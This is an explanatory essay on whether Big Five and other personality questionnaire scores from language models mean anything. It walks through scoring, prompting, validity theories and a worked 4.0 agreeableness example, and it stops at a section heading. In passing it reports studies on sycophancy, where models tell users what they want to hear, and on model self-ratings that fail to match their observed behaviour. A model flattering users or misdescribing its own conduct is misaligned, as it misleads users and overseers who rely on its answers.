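# Can personality questionnaire scores from language models be interpreted?

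## What a personality score is and how one is obtained from a language model

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, and respondents rate how well each one describes them. Psychologists call these answers self-report. The Big Five Inventory, which many studies of language models reuse, has 44 items. Each item completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who…" (for example, "is talkative" or "worries a lot"), and the answers run from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. A simple formula turns the answers into one score per trait. A trait is a lasting tendency to behave, think or feel in a certain way across situations, unlike a passing state such as fear or elation.

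Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also fill in personality questionnaires, and researchers have published scores for dozens of models. But researchers disagree about whether testing models this way is worthwhile. *The Personality Trap* (2026), a study of the human-like characters that models write, lists five groups that gave Big Five tests to models and finds support for calling such assessments valid and reliable. It also lists three other groups that argue against using self-report tests on models.

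### The Big Five

The Big Five, the most widely used description of human personality, are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) traces them to studies of dictionary words. These studies were based on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that people have coined words for most of the personality differences that matter in social life. In 1936, Allport and Odbert collected almost 18,000 terms from an unabridged English dictionary that distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Cattell reduced 4,500 of the trait terms to 35 variables, largely because the computations for a larger set were impractical in the 1940s.

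The computation was factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a smaller number of dimensions that could account for the correlations among many ratings. If people rated high on "talkative" also tend to be rated high on "assertive" and "energetic", the three words belong to one factor. Fiske analysed 22 of Cattell's variables in 1949 and found much the same factors whether the ratings came from the people themselves, their peers or psychological staff. Tupes and Christal reanalysed eight samples in 1961 and found five strong, recurring factors and nothing else of consequence. Goldberg named them the Big Five in 1981, to emphasise how broad each one is, and later recovered them from self-ratings on 1,710 adjectives. The scheme met plenty of opposition, and in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* Goldberg credits much of its popularity to critics who tried and failed to replace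 it.

The definitions below condense those of John and colleagues, and the items come from the Big Five Inventory. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less.

| Trait | What it covers | A forward-keyed item | A reverse-keyed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Breadth, depth and originality of mental life | Has an active imagination | Prefers work that is routine |
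| Conscientiousness | Impulse control that helps with tasks and goals: planning, following rules, thinking before acting | Does a thorough job | Tends to be disorganized |
| Extraversion | An energetic approach to the social and material world | Is talkative | Tends to be quiet |
| Agreeableness | A prosocial orientation towards others, as against antagonism | Is helpful and unselfish with others | Tends to find fault with others |
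| Neuroticism | Anxiety, sadness and tension, as against an even temper | Worries a lot | Is relaxed, handles stress well |

The factors describe how people differ from one another, so finding them requires answers from many people. The analysis does not settle what a trait is. John and colleagues report that researchers in the dictionary tradition tend to stay agnostic, while McCrae and Costa treat the five as causes of behaviour with a basis in biology. If traits are causes, it is informative to say that Paul goes to parties because he is extraverted; if the word only summarises what Paul usually does, the explanation is circular. Psychologists can use human scores without resolving this because the scores have been shown to predict other things. More conscientious people, for instance, tend to perform better across a wide range of jobs and live longer. A language model's score on the same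 questionnaire is given the same trait name, but this evidence of prediction applies only to human scores.

### From ten answers to one number

Answers to reverse-keyed items need recoding before they can be combined with the rest. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of items, gives the usual rule. Answers to forward-keyed items count as 1 to 5 in the order given, while answers to reverse-keyed items are subtracted from 6, so a 1 counts as 5 and a 2 counts as 4. An IPIP score is the sum of the resulting numbers, whereas a Big Five Inventory score is their mean.

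An invented example will serve from here on. A language model answers ten agreeableness items, five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed. One of the IPIP agreeableness scales has exactly this shape, with items such as "Sympathize with others' feelings" on one side and "Insult people" on the other. Suppose the model gives these answers:

- forward-keyed items: 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, with a mean of 4.6;
- reverse-keyed items: 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, with a raw mean of 2.6, which recodes to 6 − 2.6 = 3.4.

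The agreeableness score is the mean of all ten recoded answers, (4.6 + 3.4) / 2 = 4.0. Summing the answers instead would give 40 out of a possible 50.

Averaging hides differences between answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. A model with a mean of 4.0 on the forward-keyed items and a raw mean of 2.0 on the reverse-keyed ones would also score 4.0, but its two halves would agree perfectly. In the example, the halves are 1.2 points apart, which might reflect a tendency to agree with whatever the item states.

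A 4.0 also lacks a point of comparison. Psychologists compare a raw score with the scores of a norm group, a representative sample of people who took the same test. The instructions for a 50-item IPIP questionnaire also tell people to describe themselves in relation to others they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. A language model has no sex, age or acquaintances on which to base that comparison. Without a norm group, a 4.0 places the answers one point above the middle of the response scale, but it does not show that the model is more agreeable than most people or most models.

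### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, write the step as

P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ)

Here xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ is all the text so far, and θ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The function f assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

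Training usually has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of books, articles and websites, which produces a base model. Post-training then uses a smaller set of human-written examples, or human judgements of the model's outputs, to make the base model follow instructions and answer like an assistant. Most published scores come from models that have gone through both phases, because the public uses those models.

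Everything the user supplies goes into the prompt, the text that the model continues. For a questionnaire, the prompt typically contains an instruction, the item and the permitted answers. It can also assign the model a persona, a character to play, which may change the answers without changing the model's parameters.

The last factor that affects the score is the rule for picking a token. Suppose that after the item "Sympathize with others' feelings" the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to the answer "3", 0.60 to "4" and 0.35 to "5". Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the answer is 4 every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so about a third of the runs yield a 5, and the average over many runs is 4.3. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the spread. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add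 up to 1. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.01, 0.74 and 0.25, and the long-run average falls to about 4.25. The same model can therefore average 4, 4.25 or 4.3 on this item, depending on the settings the researcher chose.

### Giving a model the questionnaire

Two studies show how much the procedures can differ. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models, now old, from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. They presented each item separately so that earlier items could not influence the answer. They then compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the permitted answers as continuations of the prompt and counted the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write anything. In the example above, this method gives a 4.

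Their prompts also put a short biography before each item, with an instruction to respond in a way that matched it. One of the 50 biographies mentions a fondness for mushroom ravioli and a job in an animal shelter. The researchers varied the biography, the introductory wording and the format of the answer scale, and collected 1,250 sets of responses per model. They needed this variation because standard checks on a questionnaire rely on differences between respondents, and one model under one fixed prompt produces almost none. As a result, the scores describe a model role-playing many briefly described people.

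Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, put the whole questionnaire into one prompt and had the model write out its answers. They gave 22 models 11 inventories in Russian at several temperature settings, with three independent runs at each setting. They tried several prompts and used the one that produced the fewest refusals and the most answers in a usable format. DeepSeek-R1 still left 53 answers missing, mostly because of formatting failures, and GPT-OSS-20B left 17 missing because it declined on safety grounds or asked for more information about the user. Scores on the depression and anxiety scales varied most between runs and temperatures. Extraversion and neuroticism scores from the Eysenck Personality Inventory, a general personality questionnaire, also varied considerably, but scores on two other such questionnaires,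 the BFI-2 and the 16PF, barely changed.

Steady scores across repeated runs of one prompt show that sampling adds little noise, but not that the scores would stay the same under another prompt. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), which treats 50 models as respondents to 45 human questionnaires, warns that scores can shift substantially when the prompt's wording changes.

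Prompts also differ in whom they address. One of the prompts in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) forbids role-play and tells the model to answer as the current AI model, from its "usual stable tendencies", and to reply "N/A" to any item that has no stable counterpart in an AI system. This is close to the opposite of supplying a biography, and it assumes that the model can tell which items apply to it. To interpret a score of 4.0, a reader therefore needs to know the exact model version, the full prompt, whether the items were presented singly or together, how the researchers extracted the answers, the temperature and the number of runs.

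### Who reports such scores, and why

Some researchers want to describe products that millions of people talk to. Fedorinina and colleagues suggest that personality profiles might one day help people choose a system that suits their own traits. Ye and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that recent models score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, a profile that suits an assistant. But Fedorinina and colleagues report high neuroticism in almost all of their 22 models. Their inventories, language, prompts and models all differed from those in the earlier work, so the conflict is hard to trace to one cause. It does show that quoting a model's "personality" without the procedure used to measure it is risky.

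Some researchers also measure personality in language models for safety reasons. Serapio-García and colleagues point to chatbots that displayed undesirable personalities in public, and hope that measuring broad tendencies will complement work on specific harms. Fedorinina and colleagues included scales for narcissism, hostility and depression because they worry that a model could pass unhealthy patterns on to its users or reinforce them.

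A third group wants to use models in place of human participants in surveys and experiments, a practice called silicon sampling. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) evaluates this use with questionnaires. The model's own character, if it has one, is unwanted in this setting because its answers are meant to match those of the people it replaces.

These uses require different things of the score. Someone replacing survey respondents with a model needs its answers to be distributed like human answers. A safety team needs a score that predicts conduct outside the questionnaire, and someone writing a product description may need only a manner that persists from one conversation to the next. The same score of 4.0 could be good enough for one use and useless for the others, so it matters whether one reads it as a human trait, a stable disposition of the model, the character the model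 is presenting, or just a way of answering questionnaires.

### Two senses of "no theory of its own personality"

People who doubt these scores sometimes object that a language model has no theory of its own personality. The phrase covers two separate complaints.

There is no agreed scientific account of what personality would be in a language model. Theories of human traits do not carry over easily. McCrae and Costa root traits in genes and brain structures, which a model lacks. In Hogan's theory, which John and colleagues also describe, trait words are tools that observers use to encode a person's reputation. That idea might transfer better, since users do form impressions of chatbots, but nobody has shown that a model's reputation has the five-part structure of a human one. Ye and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining a model's "construct" (the attribute that a test is meant to measure)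 as a systematic pattern of responses, with no claim about a psychological state behind it. Fedorinina and colleagues likewise use "personality" for patterns of questionnaire answers and deny that their profiles show traits in the human sense. These definitions are honest, but they leave open whether the pattern extends beyond the questionnaire, which is what most readers of a score want to know. Ye and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that human-derived traits may not apply to models at all, and that the field needs theories made for models.

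The other complaint is that the model may have no self-knowledge to report. A person who rates the item "is helpful and unselfish with others" can recall how they have behaved. A model produces the most likely continuation of a prompt, which need not draw on any information about how the model behaves elsewhere.

Either complaint could be true while the other is false. If researchers settled on a good theory, in which agreeableness in a model is its tendency to cooperate and to give way in disagreements, and measured this over thousands of conversations, they could find that the model has a definite level of agreeableness but rates itself wrongly. The 4.0 would then be a poor measure of a real attribute, and observation would be a better one. Psychologists already measure personality without self-report when teachers rate the children in their classes.

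Conversely, a model might accurately predict its own behavior, including how often it will give way when a user pushes back, even if researchers did not know whether that habit was a trait, a by-product of training or part of a role. People could likewise truthfully call themselves talkative or quarrelsome long before anyone ran a factor analysis. The model's self-report would be correct, but researchers would still need a reason to call what it reported agreeableness.

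## State what the score is supposed to mean

The statement "This model's mean recoded answer to ten items was 4.0" needs no theory, because anyone with the answers can check the arithmetic. "This model is agreeable" is a much broader claim, because it covers things nobody has observed, such as how the model will treat a rude user or answer ten other items. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the number cannot mean what it would mean for a person.

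A theory of the construct defines agreeableness and states what should follow from it and what should be unrelated to it, so that evidence can count for or against the claim that a score measures it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, researchers need to report only the correlation and the conditions of the study. If someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant. The test might measure academic ambition, in which case the result should change when the threat is to the students' money instead of their grades.

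The American professional standards for testing define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, calls this a consensus definition, though it follows a century of disagreement. Theorists still differ over what kind of support is needed, and a researcher would handle a score of 4.0 quite differently depending on which of three accounts they followed.

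### Cronbach and Meehl: a place in a network

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate and expect test performance to reflect. Its meaning comes from the laws in which it occurs, which may be statistical. These laws can connect observable things with each other, constructs with observable things, or constructs with other constructs. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws a nomological network. Some of the laws must involve observable things, or no result could count against the theory.

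To validate a test, a researcher adds the claim "this test measures anxiety proneness" to the network, derives predictions and checks them. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class or vocational aims, which makes academic ambition an unlikely explanation. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed.

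To apply this to the 4.0, a researcher would need a network for language models. The researcher might expect agreeable models to soften their criticism, cooperate in bargaining games and concede readily when a user objects, and expect skill at arithmetic to be unrelated to agreeableness. The researcher would also need many scores, because a single 4.0 cannot correlate with anything. These could come from dozens of models, which would show how models differ, or from one model under many prompts, which would show how the effects of prompts differ.

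Researchers would also have to agree on what they mean by agreeableness. Cronbach and Meehl note that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test is valid and the other that it is not. The risk is just as great with language models, since some people would call giving way to a mistaken user agreeable and others would call it a fault of a different kind. Researchers also can't simply borrow the network built for humans. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that a network built for models could look completely different and might share no constructs with the human one.

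Even partial evidence can limit how much of the variation in a test's scores could reflect the intended trait. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the systematic variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task, 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity, which puts the true share between 36% and 84%. Similarly, if agreeableness scores from many models correlated 0.5 with a tendency to agree with any statement, at least a quarter of their systematic variation would be unrelated to agreeableness.

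### Borsboom and colleagues: a cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because heat makes the mercury expand, which changes the reading. On this account, researchers should study the process that leads from the attribute to the score, and correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity.

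The two accounts can disagree about the same model. Suppose developers reward polite conversation during post-training and separately reward flattering self-descriptions. Models with more of both kinds of training will cooperate more and also score higher on agreeableness, so the scores will correlate with conduct. Cronbach and Meehl could count this correlation as evidence for the test's validity. The test fails by Borsboom and colleagues' definition, because making a model more cooperative would not by itself change its answers. This matters even to someone who only wants to predict conduct, because the scores would stop predicting it as soon as a developer changed one of the rewards and left the other alone.

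To defend the 4.0 on this account, a researcher would have to say what agreeableness in the model consists of and show that changing it changes the answers. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) apply the two conditions to language models and object that researchers rarely acknowledge either one. A model will always produce some response, so researchers can always compute a score, whether or not the trait exists. Peereboom and colleagues hold that statistical checks can make a measurement claim more plausible, but that only a substantive theory can justify it, and machine psychology does not have one yet. Sühr and colleagues (2025) note that researchers can change one thing at a time and observe the effect on the same model, which they cannot do with people. To use this advantage, researchers would first need to know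 what to change.

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, argues that a latent variable can account for differences between people without acting as a cause within any one of them. So even good evidence that agreeableness explains why models differ would not show that it explains why this model scored 4.0.

### Kane: an argument with steps

Kane (1990) complains in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* that the testing standards of the time gave plenty of advice on how to collect each kind of evidence but little on which kind to collect, so testers tended to choose whatever was convenient. Kane proposes that testers first write out an interpretive argument, the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from the score to a conclusion or decision. They then build a validity argument, which evaluates that chain and concentrates on its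 most doubtful parts. Kane's later article, *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, calls the chain an interpretation/use argument. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide for educators, lists four inferences in the chain, starting with scoring what the tester observed.

Suppose that a team wants to release a chatbot for a counselling service because it scored 4.0 on agreeableness. Their argument might run as follows:

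- the ten answers, correctly recoded, give 4.0;
- the chatbot would score about the same with other wordings and other agreeableness items;
- models with such scores treat distressed people kindly;
- a chatbot that treats distressed people kindly is safe to release.

The first step is arithmetic, and repeated testing can check the second. Checking the third requires observing real or simulated conversations. The last is doubtful even if all the others hold, because a kind chatbot can still give dangerous advice. A researcher who uses the model in place of survey respondents could drop the last two steps, but would instead need to show how closely the distribution of its answers matches that of human answers.

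Kane judges validity by the evidence for an interpretation, so an interpretation could be valid but false. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013), a reply to Kane, gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed burning materials released. They had evidence for interpreting certain measurements as measurements of phlogiston, but phlogiston does not exist. Cronbach and Meehl accept a similar risk when they write that researchers can adopt a construct but never demonstrate that it is correct. The objection matters little in practice for a score of 4.0, because the evidence about personality in models is still too mixed to support any theory well.

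Kane's account is the most useful of the three for someone who already has a score, because it starts from the conclusion they want to draw. But if that conclusion is that the model *has* some attribute, one step in the argument for it will be that the attribute exists and produced the answers, which is the claim Borsboom and colleagues want tested.

### Four readings of a 4.0

Most of the conclusions that people draw from a personality score fall under one of four readings.

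| Reading | What a 4.0 would mean | The least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A human trait | The model has the attribute that psychologists call agreeableness in people, to a degree that is comparable with theirs | The items relate to the trait in the same way in models and people (measurement invariance), and the scores show the links with conduct and observers' ratings that human scores show |
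| 2. A stable disposition of the model | The model tends to be accommodating across users, tasks and prompts, whether or not this resembles anything in people | Similar scores under different wordings and in different contexts, and successful predictions of conduct outside the questionnaire |
| 3. The character being presented | The persona that the model is playing, or that it learned to present in training, is agreeable | Scores that change as expected when the persona changes, and other text from the same persona that fits the score |
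| 4. A way of answering questionnaires | Under this procedure, the model's answers to these items average 4.0 | A full description of the procedure, and enough repeated runs to show how much the score varies |

More than one reading can be correct. If training gave a model a persona that persists in nearly every conversation, the persona's agreeableness is also a stable disposition, so readings 2 and 3 both hold. Reading 4 is true of any correctly computed score, even when the evidence for the others fails. The choice of reading also affects which details matter. In the example, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed halves are 1.2 points apart. Under reading 4, this gap is one more fact about how the model answers, but under the other readings someone has to explain it before using the average.

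Some researchers avoid claims about inner causes by defining personality as a pattern of behaviour. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), which introduces a personality test made for models, takes this approach from a school called descriptive psychology. Under this definition, a person who often speaks in a commanding tone is assertive, but the word doesn't explain why they speak that way. Researchers who use this definition still need to examine conversations to find out whether a model that rejects the item "Insult people" insults anyone.

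### Whether human tests on models are an "ontological error"

In a 2025 position paper, Sühr and colleagues argue against reading 1. They say that treating a model's results on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits is an ontological error, a mistake about what kind of thing the score refers to.

Part of the argument is that psychologists build each test for a target group. They reduce human behaviour to a few traits, write items for that group, collect answers from a sample of it and keep the items that work. The questionnaire that Sühr and colleagues use as their example was built for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, not for language models. Outside the target group, scores can vary for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. If sixth-graders took an undergraduate mathematics exam, their marks might depend mostly on how well they could look up answers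 on a phone without being noticed.

Sühr and colleagues express the relation between a trait and the answer to item i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the level of the trait, αᵢ is the expected answer when ξ is zero, λᵢ (the item's loading) is how much the answer changes with the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Take the item "Sympathize with others' feelings", and suppose that in people α is 3.6 and λ is 0.6, with ξ in standard deviations from the human average. People one standard deviation above average then answer 4.2 on average, and people one standard deviation below answer 3.0. Now suppose that in models α is 4.2 and λ is 0. A model will answer 4.2 on average however agreeable it is. The same answer is informative about a person and uninformative about a model.

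Researchers can treat a human score and a model's score as equivalent only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance across humans and models. This means that respondents with the same trait level ξ have the same distribution of answers X whichever group g they belong to, or F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ).

The other part of the argument is that human traits summarise what people with bodies do. Models do different things, so summarising their behaviour well may require different traits. A human questionnaire might then fail to predict a model's behaviour even if every item had the same loading for models as for people.

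Both points show that nobody can assume a human test works on language models, but they don't show that the models lack agreeableness. Sühr and colleagues admit that they cannot prove that language models have no personality. They can only check whether the human measurement model fits the answers. If it doesn't, either the test is flawed or personality, if language models have it at all, works differently in them. The comparison with a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm is therefore slightly unfair, because we already know that a robot arm has no pulse. "Unsupported inference" would describe the mistake better than "ontological error". The argument is strong against reading 1 and irrelevant to reading 4. For readings 2 and 3, it is a reason to test the score against behaviour, and the score could still pass.

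### Six characteristics of a trait

*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list of requirements, made up of six characteristics that many psychological frameworks give to human traits. In these frameworks, traits are internal factors that are stable over time, consistent across situations and relevant to behaviour. They also capture differences between individuals and provide good descriptive summaries of a person. The paper reviews Big Five studies of models for each characteristic and concludes that models fully meet none of the six. Some of these requirements are fairer than others.

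If a score is supposed to measure a stable disposition, it is fair to require that it be consistent across situations. Zierahn and colleagues cite a dozen studies in which scores changed with the prompt or the context. They also object that models take on whatever personality a prompt assigns, but this is weaker evidence. People can also answer as a hostile character when told to, and nobody concludes that they have no traits of their own. Score changes are stronger evidence against a stable disposition when the prompt was only reworded and didn't assign a role.

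Under every reading except the fourth, it is also fair to ask for evidence that the scores are relevant to behaviour. Zierahn and colleagues find this evidence mixed. In some studies, researchers assigned a personality in the prompt and then saw effects on social media posts, essays or risk-taking, which supports reading 3. In others, models' self-reported traits did not consistently predict social bias, honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which counts against reading 2.

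Stability over time means less for a model than for a person. People age and go through upheavals, so a similar score ten years later is informative. A model's parameters stay the same until the developer changes them, so a repeated test mostly shows how noisy the sampling is or whether the developer has updated the model. Zierahn and colleagues report similar scores over time in some studies and limited stability in another, and call the evidence inconclusive. One could instead test whether a score persists from one release to the next, but a new release may be better thought of as a different respondent.

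The requirement of individual differences is hard to meet because most published profiles are alike. Zierahn and colleagues attribute this to social desirability bias, a tendency to give answers that make a good impression. But the profiles could also be alike because developers trained most models to be agreeable, just as every dog that graduates from a guide-dog school may be calm. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Someone choosing between models needs a scale on which their scores differ. This isn't necessary for finding out whether one particular model is agreeable, although the scale will be hard to validate if every model gets the same score.

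Zierahn and colleagues question descriptive summaries by pointing to items such as "I leave my belongings around", which cannot apply to a language model, and to models that refuse to answer. This is a good argument against those items but a weaker one against the trait names, since "Insult people" describes something a chatbot can do, and researchers could write more items like it. Researchers would have to test whether five human dimensions are the best summary of how models differ. *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, examines whether Big Five inventories describe models appropriately, capture differences across models, and reflect internal factors.

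Internal factors are the hardest of the six to judge. In one sense every model has them, because any regularity in its answers comes from its parameters and the prompt. In a stricter sense, a model has an internal factor for agreeableness only if a single internal attribute causes all its agreeableness answers. Borsboom and colleagues require the stricter sense, and it is not clear that human personality tests could meet that requirement.

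### Whether the demand proves too much

It may be too strict to require a theory of what causes a trait before interpreting scores on it. The Big Five describe how people differ, and psychologists have no agreed theory of what causes them. The requirement would therefore make people's agreeableness scores meaningless too, which few psychologists would accept.

Human tests do have serious weaknesses. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown, because few researchers have tested them against a nomological network as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. When Peereboom and colleagues gave a validated 60-item questionnaire to 365 British adults, even their answers fitted its intended structure only moderately well.

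The usual reply is that evidence has given human scores their meaning, and Cronbach and Meehl show how this can happen before a theory is complete. One of their examples is a scale that was built by testing hospital patients diagnosed with "psychopathic personality". It is part of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, students whose peers judged them irresponsible, pupils who later dropped out of high school, and Broadway actors. No short definition covers both the hunters and the actors. Yet clinicians who knew the test would have predicted these results, which gave the scale a meaning well beyond the original patients.

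There is much more evidence of the same kind for the Big Five. Adults largely keep their rank on these traits over periods of years, and their self-ratings agree moderately with ratings by people who know them well. Scores also predict outcomes such as job performance and length of life, although *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* notes that extraversion, agreeableness and openness predict good performance only sometimes and in some occupations. None of this evidence depends on knowing what agreeableness is made of.

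The reply succeeds, so critics should not insist on a complete causal theory of agreeableness in models, because human psychology has managed without one. But they can reasonably ask for comparable evidence that models' scores persist across contexts, that observers see the same tendency, and that the scores predict conduct.

The reply does not fully answer Borsboom and colleagues. Stable scores and good predictions show that a questionnaire tracks something, but not that it is a single attribute or that it causes the answers. This doubt applies to tests of humans as well as models. It is a reason to be cautious about explaining behaviour by traits, but a much weaker reason not to use scores to predict behaviour.

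### Validating one reading and concluding with another

The most common mistake is to collect evidence for a modest interpretation of the scores and then state a more ambitious one. Sühr and colleagues give a simplified example, which they say resembles a substantial body of work. In it, researchers ask whether the personality profiles of language models match those of humans. They give a model a Big Five questionnaire, find no significant difference between its average scores and the human averages, and conclude that the profiles match.

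A model could easily get this result without having a personality. On the questionnaire in the example, which has 12 items per trait, the human averages run from 2.89 for negative emotionality (neuroticism) to 3.66 for agreeableness. Random answers from 1 to 5 would average 3, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 for a 12-item scale. A model that strongly agreed with everything would also score 3, because half the items are reverse-keyed. A small study can also fail to find a significant difference because it has too little data. A score of 4.0 on ten items is harder to produce by chance, since it is about 2.2 standard deviations above the random average. But ruling out random answers shows only that the model responds to the items systematically, which is still reading 4.

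Wording can also lead people to confuse one reading with another. Fedorinina and colleagues borrow the phrase "stable behavioral tendencies" from McCrae and Costa, who use it for lasting features of people. In their paper, it means only that answers stay consistent across generation settings, which is reading 4. Yet their title asks whether a model is an aggressive narcissist with depression, which suggests reading 1. Someone who sees only the title, or a chart of the scores, will probably remember the stronger claim.

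Persona studies, such as the one by Serapio-García and colleagues, carry a similar risk. If a model's scores vary in an orderly way across the biographies it acts out, and match what it writes in character, they support reading 3. Using them to claim that the model has a trait without a biography moves to reading 2, which needs evidence from other prompts.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating missing evidence as disproof. Zierahn and colleagues describe the findings on stability over time as insufficient and inconclusive, and those on behaviour as mixed, yet they state that personality inventories do not measure stable traits in language models comparable to human personality. Their review supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody has shown that the inventories do. Reading 1 of the 4.0 is therefore unsupported, but the model may still have a consistently accommodating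 manner, which the questionnaire may detect well, badly or not at all.

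## Decide whether the model has to know itself

A questionnaire could pick up an accommodating manner in two ways. When someone agrees with "I am patient", the answer can serve as a report, which is informative only if they have some access to how patiently they behave. The answer can also serve as a sign, which is informative if it correlates with something the reader cares about, whether or not the answer is true. A doctor can learn from a cough in this way, because coughs go with certain illnesses even if the patient knows nothing about lungs.

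The two uses can lead to opposite conclusions from the same answer. Suppose hot-tempered people agree with "I never lose my temper" more often than calm people do, because calm people remember the exceptions. Most people who agreed would then be wrong about themselves, but their agreement would be a good sign of a hot temper.

The objection that a language model has no self-knowledge therefore applies only to reading its answers as reports about itself. The answers may still be signs of its personality.

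### Meehl's defence of structured tests

Psychologists met the same complaint about people. In a 1945 article, Paul Meehl, who later wrote the paper on construct validity with Cronbach, defended personality tests with fixed statements and answers. Critics who preferred open-ended tests such as inkblots objected that these structured tests rely on respondents to know the truth about themselves and to tell it. Meehl replied that the tester need not assume either. He treated an answer as verbal behaviour, and research has to find out what other behaviour it goes with. If a hypochondriac claims to have many headaches, the tester is interested in the claim, not the number of headaches. *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2005), which introduces a journal issue in Meehl's honour, describes the article as an impassioned case for a strictly empirical approach to building tests.

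The main example of that approach is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), the clinical questionnaire with the scale on which careless hunters and Broadway actors both scored high. Hathaway and McKinley built its clinical scales by empirical keying. They gave about 500 statements to patients with a particular diagnosis and to a comparison group, largely visitors to the hospital, and compared how often each group answered "true" to each statement. Statements that the two groups answered differently went into the scale for that diagnosis. The answer that was more common among the patients raised the score, whatever the wording seemed to imply.

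Answering "false" to one of these statements, "I sometimes tease animals", adds to the depression score. Depressed people may be less playful, or more anxious to seem blameless, but the scoring doesn't depend on knowing which, or on whether the respondent really leaves animals alone. The people who used the test did not take candour for granted. They could adjust other scores using the MMPI's K scale, which Meehl developed to detect defensive answering.

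Meehl's argument shows that a score can be useful without accurate self-knowledge, but self-knowledge may still contribute to many human scores. Most Big Five items refer fairly directly to the trait, and people's self-ratings agree moderately with their acquaintances' ratings, which suggests that many of the answers are reasonably accurate reports of the trait as well as signs of it.

### What the sign reading costs

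Doctors can interpret a cough because they have seen many coughing patients and found out what was wrong with them. Researchers also need data to link an answer to a disposition, and a link found in one population may not hold in another.

Suppose that 60% of depressed patients and 40% of the comparison group answer "false" to the item about teasing animals. A "false" is then 60/40 = 1.5 times as likely from a depressed patient as from someone in the comparison group. Now suppose that 98% of language models answer "false", however they behave, because developers train them to sound kind. The ratio between models that behave differently is then 1, so a "false" gives no information about how a model behaves.

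To use agreeableness items as signs in models, a researcher would need a separate measure of accommodating behavior, such as how often each model gives way to a mistaken user. They would look for items whose answers separate accommodating models from stubborn ones, then check those items on models they had not used in the selection. The check is essential because some items will separate the two groups by chance. With 500 items and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 25 would pass even if none had any connection with behavior. There are also only a few dozen widely used models, and many are closely related.

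A correlation between answers and behavior that held for earlier models might also fail for later ones, because developers change their training methods from one release to the next. Hathaway and McKinley, by contrast, could expect next year's patients to resemble this year's. The little evidence that exists is not encouraging. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the self-ratings of nine models were unrelated or inversely related to human ratings of them on every factor except verbosity. Evidence from humans doesn't justify reading a model's 4.0 as a sign, so the next question is whether its answers could work as reports instead.

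### What would count as self-knowledge

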